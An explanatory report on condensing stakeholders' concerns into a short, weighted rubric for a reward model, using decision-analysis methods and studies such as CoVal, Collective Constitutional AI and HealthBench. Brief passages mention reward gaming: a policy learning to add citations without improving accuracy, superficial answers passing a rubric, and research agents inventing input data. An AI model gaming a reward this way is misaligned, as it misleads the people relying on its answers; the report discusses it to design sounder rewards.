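# Turning Stakeholders' Concerns into a Small Set of Criteria for a Reward Model

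## The task and the terms it needs

Developers of language models now consult outsiders, from members of the public to physicians, about how those models should behave. The answers form a long list in which many items overlap and some contradict each other. To train a model on them, developers must reduce the list to a few dimensions on which a program can score a response, and choose a rule that combines the scores into one number. Public-sector analysts have faced the same problem since the 1970s, in decisions such as where to build an airport. Their field, multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), has methods for comparing options on several criteria and combining the scores.

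In this report, a *concern* is anything a stakeholder says should count in judging the system, before anyone has sorted or defined it. A *criterion* is a defined dimension on which someone scores a response. Writers on multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) also call a criterion an "objective" or "attribute".

### From fifteen statements to four

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset from the AI company OpenAI, is a good example of the task. The team recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and showed each up to 20 prompts on value-laden subjects. For each prompt, participants ranked four candidate responses, then rated six statements about what a response might do, on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also add their own statements. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 statements, an average of 15.4 per prompt. The team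 then cut each prompt's list to at most four compatible items. A language model did much of the merging, and people reviewed the result.

One of the prompts is about whether universal basic income would help the US economy. Its long list has thirteen statements, four of which are differently worded requests for evidence from places that have tried the policy. The short list has one item on evidence, one on giving both pros and cons, one on work incentives, and one against implying that poorer people are lazy.

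Developers can reorganise a model's general rules in a similar way. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

Merging duplicate concerns takes judgment because people disagree about what counts, what the words mean, and how much each thing matters. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Many Voices, One Reward* that users look for usefulness, domain experts for correctness, and educators for clarity, evidence and safety. Some demands are incompatible. For a CoVal prompt about polygyny in rural Senegal, one statement rules out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, while another calls for Islamic context.

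Unclear wording causes a different kind of disagreement. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the report on the original survey, highlights a Model Spec sentence under which the model should generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum". Readers can interpret that sentence in several ways, and their interpretation can change which response ranks highest. A better definition may resolve this kind of disagreement, but it will not resolve one between two people who both want evidence and balance, understand both words the same way, and disagree about how much balance to give up for better evidence.

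Participants in that survey still agreed about 80% of the time with a model that ranked the same responses by the Model Spec. Their disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

### Reward model, policy, judge and rubric

A *reward model* scores responses, and developers use its scores to train another model. The classical kind is a neural network that learns from pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one, and it returns a single number without reasons. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a newer kind that writes a critique before it gives a verdict. They found that the critique was flawed in 20 to 30% of the cases where the verdict was right, so stakeholders can't rely on it to learn whether their concern affected the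 verdict.

The *policy* is the model being trained. The term comes from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Given a prompt x, the policy assigns a probability to every possible response y, and training raises the probability of responses that score well. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual objective, which is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference version of the model. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a typical form of this training in *Rubrics as Rewards*. The policy generated 16 responses to a prompt, a second model scored them, and an update made the better-scoring ones more likely.

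That second model is the *judge*, which scores responses against written criteria. A person can do this too, but hardly at the scale of training. Gunjal and colleagues built two datasets of roughly 20,000 prompts each, and 16 responses to each prompt in a dataset of that size would make 320,000 responses to check against several criteria each. The judge usually answers yes or no for each criterion. It can use only the text it is given, so anything a stakeholder meant but nobody wrote down has no effect on the score. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for training models that answer questions about images, the judge receives the response and the criterion but not the image.

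A *rubric* is the written list of criteria, usually with weights, that the judge applies. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 items for each prompt and label each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. They then converted the labels to weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They also tried one generic list for all prompts, with equal weights and items such as "response is concise". It did worse than the prompt-specific rubrics, which they attributed to the generic items missing requirements of individual prompts. This result gives reason to doubt that training on five broad values alone would work well. It doesn't rule out short lists in general, because no stakeholder helped write this one and nobody had set its weights. A likely arrangement is a short general list from which a person or a model writes the items for each prompt.

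### The same formula in both fields

Most MCDA in practice rests on the *additive model*:

V(a) = Σ w_i v_i(a)

Here a is an option, v_i(a) is its score on criterion i (by convention from 0 to 100), and w_i is that criterion's weight. V is a value function, which gives a higher number to whichever option the decision maker prefers. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, call this additive form the central model of their theory.

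Fu and colleagues and Gunjal and colleagues both compute the reward from a rubric as

R = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k

where s_k is the judge's verdict on criterion k, 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. To see that this is the additive model again, divide each weight by the total first. With u_k = w_k / Σ w_k, the reward becomes R = Σ u_k s_k, which is how *V-Rubrics* presents its own rubric score. MCDA practitioners rescale in the same way: the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British civil servants, has the weights sum to 1. The only difference left is that one scale ends at 100 and the other at 1.

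Some rubrics also list faults to avoid and give them negative weights. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the response with the absolute value of the weight whenever the fault is absent. The earlier formula therefore still applies if s_k stands for "the fault is absent" and the weight is made positive.

There are exceptions. *V-Rubrics* lets a confirmed serious error cancel the credit from everything else, which makes that criterion a *gate*, a pass-or-fail requirement that other scores cannot offset. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, with no fixed sum. This variant had the strongest results overall, but it doesn't show how much each criterion contributed, which is a serious drawback when the aim is to honour what stakeholders asked for.

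### What a weight means

In MCDA, a criterion's weight depends on its *range*, the distance between its worst and best levels among the options under consideration, so it is narrower than the general importance people tend to take it for. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, defines the weight as the value of a swing across that range, relative to the swings on the other criteria. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a British government note, gives the standard example of a family buying a car. Safety matters a great deal to the family, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, safety can't help them choose and should get a low weight.

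In Fu and colleagues' rubric training, a criterion that every response in a group meets has no effect, just as safety doesn't help someone choose between equally safe cars. They train on each response's score minus the group's average, scaled by the group's spread. The shared criterion adds the same amount to each score and to the average, so it cancels, whatever its weight.

Take three criteria from the basic-income prompt. Suppose a group of stakeholders looks at the worst and best levels among the candidate responses and decides that the swing on evidence is worth most. They rate it 100, and rate the other two swings 60 and 40 by comparison. Dividing by the total of 200 gives the weights. (All the numbers are invented; CoVal's short lists weight their items equally.)

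| Criterion | Swing rating | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites evidence from real pilots | 100 | 0.5 | 80 | 60 |
| Gives both pros and cons | 60 | 0.3 | 50 | 100 |
| Discusses work incentives | 40 | 0.2 | 100 | 100 |

Response A scores 0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 100 = 75. Response B scores 30 + 30 + 20 = 80 and wins, because the 15 points it gains on the balance criterion outweigh the 10 it loses for weaker evidence. Any weighted sum allows this kind of compensation, and stakeholders who would not accept it for some criterion need a gate instead.

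The judge's scale can also reverse the order of the responses, even when the weights and the responses stay the same. If the judge can only answer yes or no, and answers yes for scores of 70 or above, A gets 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 and B gets 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

### Six properties of a good set

Marttunen, Haag and colleagues, in *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, went through the MCDA textbooks and found that, under varying names, they ask for the same six properties in a set of criteria:

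- Complete: the criteria cover all the important consequences of the options and the stakeholders' concerns.
- Concise: the list is brief in form while still wide in scope.
- Non-redundant: no two criteria count the same thing twice, even in part.
- Understandable: any interested person can tell what each criterion means.
- Measurable: an analyst can define a scale that shows how far an option achieves it.
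- Preferentially independent: how much of one criterion people would trade for another does not depend on the levels of the rest. Only additive models need this one.

The last property is the least familiar. Morton's example is a house buyer who would like a park and a swimming pool nearby, but cares much less about the pool if there is a park. No fixed weight for the pool is right both with and without a park, so a sum will misjudge the pool's value in at least one case. There are tests for finding such pairs.

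Rubric researchers have independently arrived at part of this list. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) aims for rubrics that are comprehensive and non-redundant. Gunjal and colleagues want rubrics grounded in expert knowledge, with comprehensive coverage, weights that reflect importance, and items that a judge can check in isolation. Items that meet this last requirement may still lack preferential independence. A judge can check for a park and a pool separately, even though the pool is worth less when the park is there.

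Making a set of criteria more complete makes it less concise, and in practice people tend to favour completeness until somebody intervenes. Marttunen and colleagues give several reasons: stakeholders know their own field well and specify it in detail; some add criteria that favour the option they already prefer; and analysts keep criteria they could justify cutting, out of respect for the people who proposed them. Past a certain point, the extra detail distracts from what matters most and makes the weights less reliable. There is no agreed rule for when to stop cutting, and cutting has its own drawbacks: it removes information, merged criteria become too broad to measure, and people whose concern has vanished from the list may reject the result.

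Evidence from language models is mixed. Fu and colleagues show a rubric, written by a single generic evaluator, for a request to analyse every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. It rewards listing all the companies but has no item on whether the task is feasible, so a superficial answer covering a few famous companies could pass. In CoVal, the short lists lost very little. When Hitzig and colleagues had people rank new responses to 140 of the prompts, the short lists matched the crowd's ordering on 76% of the pairs and the full lists on 75%. A full score on a long list would also often have required an overly long answer. But no model had been trained against either kind of list before writing those responses.

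MCDA usually starts from options that already exist. Morton describes the analyst as comparing them on a common set of criteria. Public tenders are an exception, since the buyer may set the criteria and weights before seeing any bids. In reinforcement learning, the options are responses that the policy has not yet generated, and they change after each update because the policy is trained on the same score that is used to evaluate them.

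## Collecting concerns and sorting ends from means

Developers should look for missing concerns before they shorten the list. People who list what matters to them in a decision tend to leave out about half of it, and a judge can't score the concerns they omit.

### What people forget to mention

In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) ran three experiments with business students. Participants first wrote down everything that mattered to them in a particular decision. Then they ticked the concerns that applied to them on a master list of about 30 compiled by the researchers. Finally, they marked which of the ticked items matched something they had already written. The other ticked items were concerns they held but had failed to name. The table gives averages per person.

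| Decision | Usable participants | Items ticked | Already named | Recognised only on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA programme | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| MBA programme (executive students) | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The internship students were choosing an internship at the time and had a week to think, with a reminder partway through, but they still missed as much as the others.

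The concerns that participants forgot were important to them. On a nine-point scale, the internship students gave the forgotten concerns an average of 6.8, against 7.4 for the ones they had named. In the first experiment, 71% of participants had failed to name at least one of their own top five concerns. The high ratings suggest that people weren't just ticking items on a ready-made list to look thorough. They didn't rate everything highly either, since a decoy that the researchers added to the ratings, about mentoring other employees, averaged only 2.9. The figures may even understate how much participants forgot, because the researchers accepted far-fetched matches between the two lists. Bond and colleagues did not test whether forgetting concerns leads to worse decisions.

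Two years later, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, looked for causes and remedies. They sorted the items on each of the old master lists into four categories and found that people had covered one category fairly well and almost ignored another. In the first experiment, people named an average of 2.6 concerns from their best-covered category and 0.58 from their worst.

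They also tested prompts on 295 students, who had listed an average of 6.4 concerns about choosing an internship. Students who were simply asked to review their list added only 0.55 concerns on average. Those told that people usually list less than half of their significant objectives, and can find more with some thought, added 2.77. Those who were also asked for at least nine more added 4.87. Overall, students rated the additions as highly as their original entries.

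Showing people sample objectives can make them overlook more of their own. In an experiment with 158 MBA students, those who started from four sample objectives later recognised an average of 10.8 objectives that they had missed, while those without any help recognised 7.9. This fits memory research showing that seeing part of a list can make the rest harder to recall. Bond and colleagues therefore advise each stakeholder to write a list alone, try to double it, and only then look at other people's lists or a ready-made one.

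### Why the combined list is so long

Analysts of public decisions usually complain of the opposite problem, that their lists keep growing. Marttunen and colleagues note two causes besides the motives of stakeholders and analysts described earlier. Ecologists and engineers bring large sets of existing indicators and may want all of them included, and the law often requires analysts to cover many kinds of impact.

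They attribute the contrast with the experiments to the setting, since Bond and colleagues studied unaided, hypothetical, personal decisions, while public decisions have a facilitator and many parties. That can't be the whole explanation, because the internship decision was real and the 2008 paper also includes a business case with a facilitator. In 1995 Keeney began working with Seagate Software, which the disc-drive maker Seagate had formed from about a dozen acquired firms. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, then let them correct a written list of their objectives. Their combined list had 39 specific objectives. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36%, and only one had named more than half. When the managers saw the combined list, they agreed that it represented what the company wanted to achieve.

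Each person's list can be too short even when the combined list is long and repetitive. At Seagate, the average objective came up in more than four of the twelve interviews. This is a reason for developers of a reward model to ask many people, including people unlike themselves, and to expect a lot of overlap.

### How AI projects have gathered input

The best-documented attempt to collect the public's concerns is *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a project of the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It recruited a sample of 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, who had some familiarity with generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on each other's statements, to say what rules an AI should follow. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.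 Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements, leaving 275. The irrelevant statements included demands that the project's training method could not meet, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

To choose among the 275, the team first used the votes to sort participants into two opinion groups. It then scored each statement s by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it:

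GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

The team ranked the statements by group-aware consensus (GAC) and went down the ranking until it had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement with 90% agreement in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72 and just miss it. The median score was 0.70, so at least half of the statements fell below the cut-off. Three people then merged similar statements, and the final list had 75 principles, each reworded as an instruction such as "Choose the response that is most respectful."

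The team chose 95 ideas to match the constitution that Anthropic already used, in order to make training less risky and the two resulting models easier to compare. The number therefore doesn't measure how many concerns the public had. The multiplication protects a small group, since a majority elsewhere can't make up for that group's rejection of a statement. It also removes the subjects on which people disagree most. One statement put the common good above individual rights and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither was included, so the constitution doesn't address that choice. It also doesn't weight its principles, and Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve conflicts between them.

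The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than the one trained on Anthropic's in all nine social dimensions of a standard test, and did about as well in mathematics and language understanding. Huang and colleagues did not measure whether it followed each principle.

OpenAI, by contrast, already had a Model Spec and wanted to use its 2025 survey to decide what to change. It tried two methods. In the automated one, a reasoning model looked for disagreements between participants' rankings and the Spec, proposed new wording, and kept the changes that brought the Spec closer to the rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher could infer from one conversation that people would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the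 automated method missed. But no researcher could read the responses of a much larger crowd that closely.

OpenAI's reviewers then adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. Nobody asked the participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant, which OpenAI acknowledges as a limitation. *AI for Abolition?* (2025) shows that such a check is feasible on a smaller scale. In that study, researchers distilled values from interviews and focus groups and had participants check them, as a basis for judging models' output. Bond and colleagues similarly recommend that public agencies send each stakeholder the combined list, with a note on what became of their own concerns.

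OpenAI turned to experts for HealthBench, its test of how models handle health conversations. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports 262 physicians across 60 countries, 5,000 conversations, seven themes and five axes of evaluation. Each rubric item carries positive or negative points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. The test has 34 consensus criteria that recur across conversations, while each of the other criteria belongs to a single conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applies these rubrics to 3,474 of Google's AI-written search overviews. Of the 41,180 criteria involved, 6,152 (about 15%) were consensus criteria. HealthBench therefore combines a short shared list with a much longer collection of specific items.

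*GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench gives no transparent rationale for ranking one item above another. Without those reasons, it is hard to tell whether two items serve the same purpose, which makes the list harder to shorten. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a method that collects such reasons from the start. People explain why they prefer a response and state their general values for AI, and a learning algorithm condenses both into a small set of principles.

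Having a language model write the criteria is cheaper than asking people, but the model can miss what they care about. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) reports that many model-written rubrics lacked features that community members considered salient, and that some reflected confused or inaccurate ideas of the artefacts. It suggests that teams with little time at least let community members review a model's draft.

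Most of these projects showed people examples first, which Bond and colleagues advise against. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI voted on at least 30 statements before adding any, and the earliest participants saw mostly the team's own 21 seed statements. In a Dutch government project, *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an advisory board scored ten predefined dimensions from 1 to 5 before discussing them. One reason to show examples is that when Huang and colleagues piloted their survey without seed statements, confused participants often proposed things outside its scope. Examples from an unrelated subject might show people the format without steering what they say.

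### One word, two concerns

Once the list is long enough, the developer has to work out what its words mean. Two patients may both write that a health assistant should be "fair" but mean different things. One may want it to give everybody the same answer to the same question. The other may want every group to end up equally well informed, even if some people need a longer or simpler explanation.

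When merging duplicates, Collective Constitutional AI treated "The AI should be fair" as already covered by "The AI must be fair and impartial", which leans towards equal treatment. This dropped the concern of anyone who had meant equal results. Two of the seed statements pointed towards equal results, one about prioritising marginalised communities and one about rectifying historical injustices, but neither is among the 75 principles. The votes may well explain their absence, but the researchers merged the two "fair" statements based on their own reading of the word.

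Researchers on measurement would call fairness a *contested construct*. A construct is something researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from things they can. It is contested if people disagree about what it is. Huang and colleagues think that "a public's preferences" is probably a contested construct too, citing Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They acknowledge that selecting, merging and rewording statements can each make the result a less valid picture of what the public wants. They had three people merge the statements independently, which catches individual slips but doesn't help if all three understand a word in the same way and the participants meant something else.

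Splitting the word into separate items is often better. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, did this when they had a language model turn Anthropic's current constitution for Claude into rubric items. An early version had a single item for political balance, which can give the same score to a response that argues both sides fully and one that argues neither. They replaced it with two items, one for how well the response develops left-leaning arguments and one for right-leaning arguments. They also scored excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback separately. The finished rubric had 329 items, of which they used 89, mainly those on which the candidate responses differed.

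A developer can find words that stakeholders use in different senses by asking each person who used the word for one response that has the quality and one that lacks it. If their examples conflict, the list needs two entries. If the developer leaves the word vague, the judge has to choose a meaning. Shan and Shao include ambiguous wording among the factors that affect how well training on a rubric works.

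### Asking why each concern matters

Suppose a developer of a health-information assistant has consulted patients, doctors and regulators, and has twelve concerns left after clarifying the wording. These are that the assistant should get facts right, say when it is unsure, cite sources, flag emergencies, avoid suggesting dangerous doses, avoid refusing needlessly, use plain words, be warm, respect the person's choices, avoid promoting brands, protect privacy, and serve all groups equally.

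Some concerns matter only because they lead to others. Bond and colleagues call something a *fundamental objective* if people want it for its own sake in the situation at hand, and a *means objective* if it helps to achieve something else. An analyst can tell them apart by asking why each concern matters, then why that answer matters, and so on until the reply is "it just does". Drawing an arrow from each concern to whatever it helps to achieve produces a *means-ends network*. Keeney drew one for Seagate's 39 objectives.

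| Concern | Why does it matter? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct facts | People should know the truth about their health | End |
| Doubts stated | So that nobody takes a guess for a settled fact | Means to knowing the truth |
| Sources cited | So that people can check the facts | Means to knowing the truth |
| Emergencies flagged | So that people get care in time | Means to safety |
| No dangerous doses | So that nobody takes a harmful amount | Means to safety |
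| No needless refusal | So that people get an answer | Means to usable help |
| Plain words | So that people understand the answer | Means to usable help |
| Warmth | Stakeholders give different reasons | End for some, means for others |
| Respect for the person's choices | It just does | End |
| No brand promotion | So that the advice serves the patient and not a seller | Means to truth and free choice |
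| Privacy | It just does | End |
| Equal service across groups | It just does | End |

Two of the ends, safety and usable help, were not on the original list, probably because they seemed too obvious to mention. Bond and colleagues observe that asking why often uncovers new fundamental objectives like these.

Where to stop asking is partly a matter of judgment. Some patients want correct facts only to get better, which would make correctness a means to safety. Others want to know the truth about an incurable illness, and for them correctness is an end. Warmth is even less clear. A lonely patient may value it for itself, while a doctor may want it only because people who feel judged stop describing their symptoms. The developer should record both reasons, because they could lead to different decisions about warmth later.

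In MCDA, only ends should go into the formula. If an end and a means to it both have a weight, an option that does well on the means gets credit twice for the same benefit. Analysts may also leave out ends that are minor or whose implications are already obvious. Bond and colleagues give an example in which, of 30 objectives, 19 help people think up options and only 5 go into the formal analysis. A developer can likewise use a concern left out of the reward to decide which prompts to train on.

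The rule often can't be applied strictly to a reward model, because its judge has only text as input. The text doesn't show whether a person with chest pain called an ambulance, but it does show whether the response told them to, so "emergencies flagged" has to stay as a stand-in for part of safety. HealthBench also has a consensus criterion on emergency referral. MCDA analysts make the same compromise when they can't measure an end directly, and call the result a *proxy scale*.

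Whether to keep a means therefore depends on what the judge can check. If it can verify facts against a reliable medical reference, citations add little evidence of correctness, and "sources cited" can be dropped unless stakeholders want citations for another reason. If it has no such reference, citations may be the best evidence available, but relying on them is risky because a policy under training could learn to add citations without getting more facts right.

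### Why one response can't show equal service

Equal service is an end, but a judge cannot score it from a single response. Suppose a non-native speaker asks about chest pain and the response earns 80 points for quality. If responses to native speakers also average 80, that score is consistent with equal service. If they average 95, the response may be part of a pattern of worse service. The text is identical in both cases, so a judge that sees only the text must give it the same score.

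Adding up the scores of many responses doesn't solve the problem, because training maximises the average reward. With two groups of equal size, a policy that scores 80 for both has the same average as one that scores 95 for one group and 65 for the other. To see the difference, the developer has to compare the groups:

D(π) = | average quality for group A − average quality for group B |

Here π is the policy, and each average covers the questions people in that group ask and the responses the policy gives them. D is a property of the policy across many users, and it is 0 for the equal policy and 30 for the unequal one.

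Gaebler and colleagues faced a version of this problem with discrimination. An unfavourable assessment of a person may reflect relevant qualifications or demographic bias, and a judge often can't tell which from the assessment alone. They therefore generate new responses to altered versions of the prompt, for example with the demographic information removed and the rest of the task unchanged. The judge then scores whether the substance of the answer changes. This brings part of equal service back into the reward, but it requires generating more responses for each prompt.

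It covers equal treatment. Suppose people in one group tend to write shorter messages with fewer details about their symptoms. The assistant may answer every message exactly as it would if it didn't know the user's group, and still give that group worse answers on average. Only comparing answers to real users from each group would reveal this.

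## Finding criteria that count the same thing twice

Two clearly worded criteria can still reward the same thing. Because each has its own weight, that thing counts twice, which can change which response scores highest.

Take two responses to a health question. Response A is more accurate and response B is clearer. At first the rubric has two criteria with equal weights, accuracy and clarity. Then someone adds a third, "factually correct", which the judge scores exactly as it scores accuracy. (The scores are invented.)

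| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Clarity | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| **Average of the two** | **0.70** | **0.75** |
| "Factually correct" | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| **Average of all three** | **0.77** | **0.70** |

Adding the duplicate changes the winner from B to A, although neither response has changed and no stakeholder asked for accuracy to count more. The duplicate raised accuracy's share of the total weight from 1/2 to 2/3, so a point of accuracy now counts as much as two points of clarity. If w is accuracy's share, A gains 0.3w from its better facts and B gains 0.4(1 − w) from its clearer writing, so A wins when w is above 4/7, or about 0.57.

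One wrong choice between two responses would do little harm, but in training the same distortion affects every group of responses, so the policy learns to give up clarity for accuracy at a rate nobody agreed to.

The extra weight causes the damage. If the two copies split accuracy's original weight, at 0.25 each, B wins again by 0.75 to 0.70. Keeping both copies at these weights may even help, because a judge makes some random mistakes and two verdicts on the same requirement average some of them out. Psychological questionnaires repeat questions in different words partly for this reason. But developers can only split the weight between duplicates they know about.

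### Reading the criteria

The simplest way to find duplicates is to read the list and look for criteria that assess the same thing. *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) presents a guide to the faults of rubrics, which three experts developed by criticising 85 rubrics. It calls criteria redundant if they "substantially evaluate the same underlying requirement", so that the same behaviour earns or loses points more than once.

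Their main check is the additional-signal test, in which the reader asks whether scoring two criteria separately gives different information about the response or only rewards the same property twice. In the remove-one test, the reader imagines the rubric without one of the criteria. That criterion is redundant if removing it would change only the distribution of points and not what the judge evaluates. Their example is an essay rubric that gives 5 points each for clear writing, clarity of prose and writing that is easy to understand.

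Qi and colleagues also count a criterion as redundant if a broader one fully covers it. In the health-assistant list, "no dangerous doses" falls within "correct facts", because a response that recommends a dangerous dose has normally got a fact wrong. Removing the item on doses would change only how much a dangerous dose counts toward the score. But stakeholders may want it to count extra, since an overdose is worse than a wrong date. The developer can keep that emphasis without the overlap by limiting the broad criterion to facts other than doses and weighting the two criteria separately.

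One criterion can depend on another without either being redundant. A program has to compile before it can pass its tests, but many programs compile and then fail the tests, so both checks are informative.

Redundancy is fairly common, even in rubrics written by people. The experts found it in 26.3% of the human-written rubrics and 23.3% of the machine-written ones. Pairs of experts agreed about redundancy 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

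Language models are less reliable at finding redundant criteria. Qi and colleagues compared two models' judgments with expert labels on 50 new rubrics. The better model, GPT-5.2, reached an F1 of 0.64 on redundancy. F1 has a maximum of 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. Running the model five times and taking the majority answer lowered its F1 to 0.50.

Planted duplicates are easier to find. In a later version of the work, the researchers had a model add paraphrases of half the criteria in each of 60 expert-written rubrics. Their automatic redundancy score rose for these rubrics and didn't change significantly for any of the seven other faults they planted. But each paraphrase had exactly the same pass mark as its original, and overlapping criteria in a stakeholder list rarely match that closely.

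In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) applied the guide to medical rubrics, including the 1,215 in MentalHealthBench, a set of mental-health conversations. One model flagged 8.8% of them as redundant. In a sample of 200, that model flagged 17 rubrics and a second model flagged 7, but they agreed on only 5 of the 19 flagged in total. The 8.8% isn't comparable to the experts' 26.3%, because both the rubrics and the readers were different. A developer can use a model to suggest pairs for a person to read, but its count isn't a reliable estimate of how much redundancy there is.

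### Why scores move together

Reading the criteria doesn't show how a judge will apply them, so a developer can have the judge score many responses on every criterion and calculate the correlation between the scores for each pair of criteria. A correlation of 1 means the two scores rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

A high correlation can have three causes:

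- **Overlap.** The criteria describe the same property, like "accurate" and "factually correct".
- **Means and end.** Doing well on one criterion helps a response do well on the other. Plain words make a medical explanation easier to follow.
- **Common cause.** Something else affects both. A capable model tends to write answers that are both accurate and clear, and a model that crashes halfway produces neither.

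Two criteria are redundant only when they overlap. If one is a means to the other, they are different properties, and a response can have one without the other. Weighting both can still give double credit, which you can detect by asking why each concern matters, but not from the scores. Criteria that are related only through a common cause involve no double counting. If you dropped clarity because it usually accompanies accuracy, the judge would be unable to penalise an accurate answer that nobody can follow.

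In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) gave 70 management-consulting tasks to three AI research agents, which made 210 attempts. Former consultants scored each attempt from 0 to 3 on five criteria: data integrity, analytical rigour, relevance and focus, execution precision, and format. A senior consultant had already condensed a longer list into these five, partly to avoid overlap. Scores on every pair of criteria were still correlated, from 0.45 (data integrity and format) to 0.74 (data integrity and execution precision).

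Asthana and colleagues conclude that the two criteria with a correlation of 0.74 overlap heavily. Data integrity is about whether facts and figures are true, and execution precision is about whether the agent did the calculations and other operations correctly. But the researchers also point out that when an agent invents its input data, the calculations fail too. This causal link between two different faults would produce a high correlation even if the criteria didn't overlap in meaning.

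Their analysis of rejected responses gives a reason to keep both. They looked for attempts that passed at least 80% of a separate set of yes-or-no checks and scored 2 or more on four criteria, but less than 2 on the fifth. There were 12:

| Criterion below 2 | Responses |
|---|---|
| Execution precision | 5 |
| Data integrity | 4 |
| Format | 3 |
| Analytical rigour | 0 |
| Relevance and focus | 0 |

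The two most strongly correlated criteria were therefore also the two that most often failed alone. If the developers had merged them because of the correlation, a response with sound data but faulty calculations would have received a middling score on the merged criterion.

Twelve cases are too few to justify dropping rigour and relevance, which may still separate good responses from very good ones. The low score also can't fully explain every rejection. Acceptance also required an average of at least 2.5, and 13 of the 42 responses that passed the checks and had no score below 2 missed that average.

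The same data show one reason that all the criteria correlate. One agent, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, received 35 zeros, all in seven responses. Since there are five criteria, each of those responses must have scored zero on every one. The published averages imply that they also passed almost none of the yes-or-no checks, so they were probably complete failures. A few responses like these raise every correlation in the table, however different the criteria are. A developer should therefore exclude complete failures and recalculate the correlations before interpreting them.

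Low correlations can mislead as well. If a judge's scores contain random error, two wordings of one requirement won't correlate perfectly. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second)

where reliability is the share of a score's variation that isn't random error. Two exact duplicates have a true correlation of 1. If each has a reliability of 0.6, their observed correlation is only 0.6, less than that between data integrity and execution precision.

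In reinforcement learning, many criteria can't be correlated with others because every response gets the same verdict. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, found that this was true of between 52% and 81% of criteria within a group of responses, depending on the dataset and model. Pooling responses to many prompts helps with a short general list that applies to all of them, but not with items written for a single prompt. Overlap among those items has to be found mostly by reading them.

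### Principal components

Twelve criteria form 66 pairs. *Principal component analysis* condenses them by finding the weighted mixture of the scores that varies most across responses, then the mixture that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If a few mixtures account for nearly all the variation, the scores contain fewer separate patterns than there are criteria.

If two criteria on standardised scales have a positive correlation r, the first principal component accounts for (1 + r)/2 of their variation. At r = 0 that is half, so neither criterion can replace the other. At r = 0.74 it is 87%.

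Asthana and colleagues inferred from an average correlation of 0.60, without running this analysis, that their five criteria reflect two or three underlying factors. Applying the method to their published correlations gives a first component that accounts for about 68% of the variation and a second that accounts for about 13%. All five criteria have similar weights in the first, so it is close to a general quality score. The second contrasts data integrity and execution precision with relevance and format, so it separates responses with correct content from responses that are on topic and well presented. A common rule of thumb is to keep only components that vary more than a single standardised criterion, which here leaves just the first.

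A developer who followed that rule would reduce the rubric to one number and miss the responses that failed on a single criterion. The method ranks patterns by how much the scores vary, but stakeholders may care most about something that rarely varies. If 1 in 1,000 responses recommends a dangerous dose, a yes-or-no criterion for this has a variance of 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.001. A criterion that half the responses meet has a variance of 0.25, about 250 times as much. Standardising both criteria removes this imbalance, but the analysis still doesn't measure how much either one matters.

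The components also make poor criteria, because each one mixes everything on the list, and a judge can't check a response for "0.45 of data integrity plus 0.46 of rigour". They are useful for finding groups of criteria that vary together, which the developer can reread.

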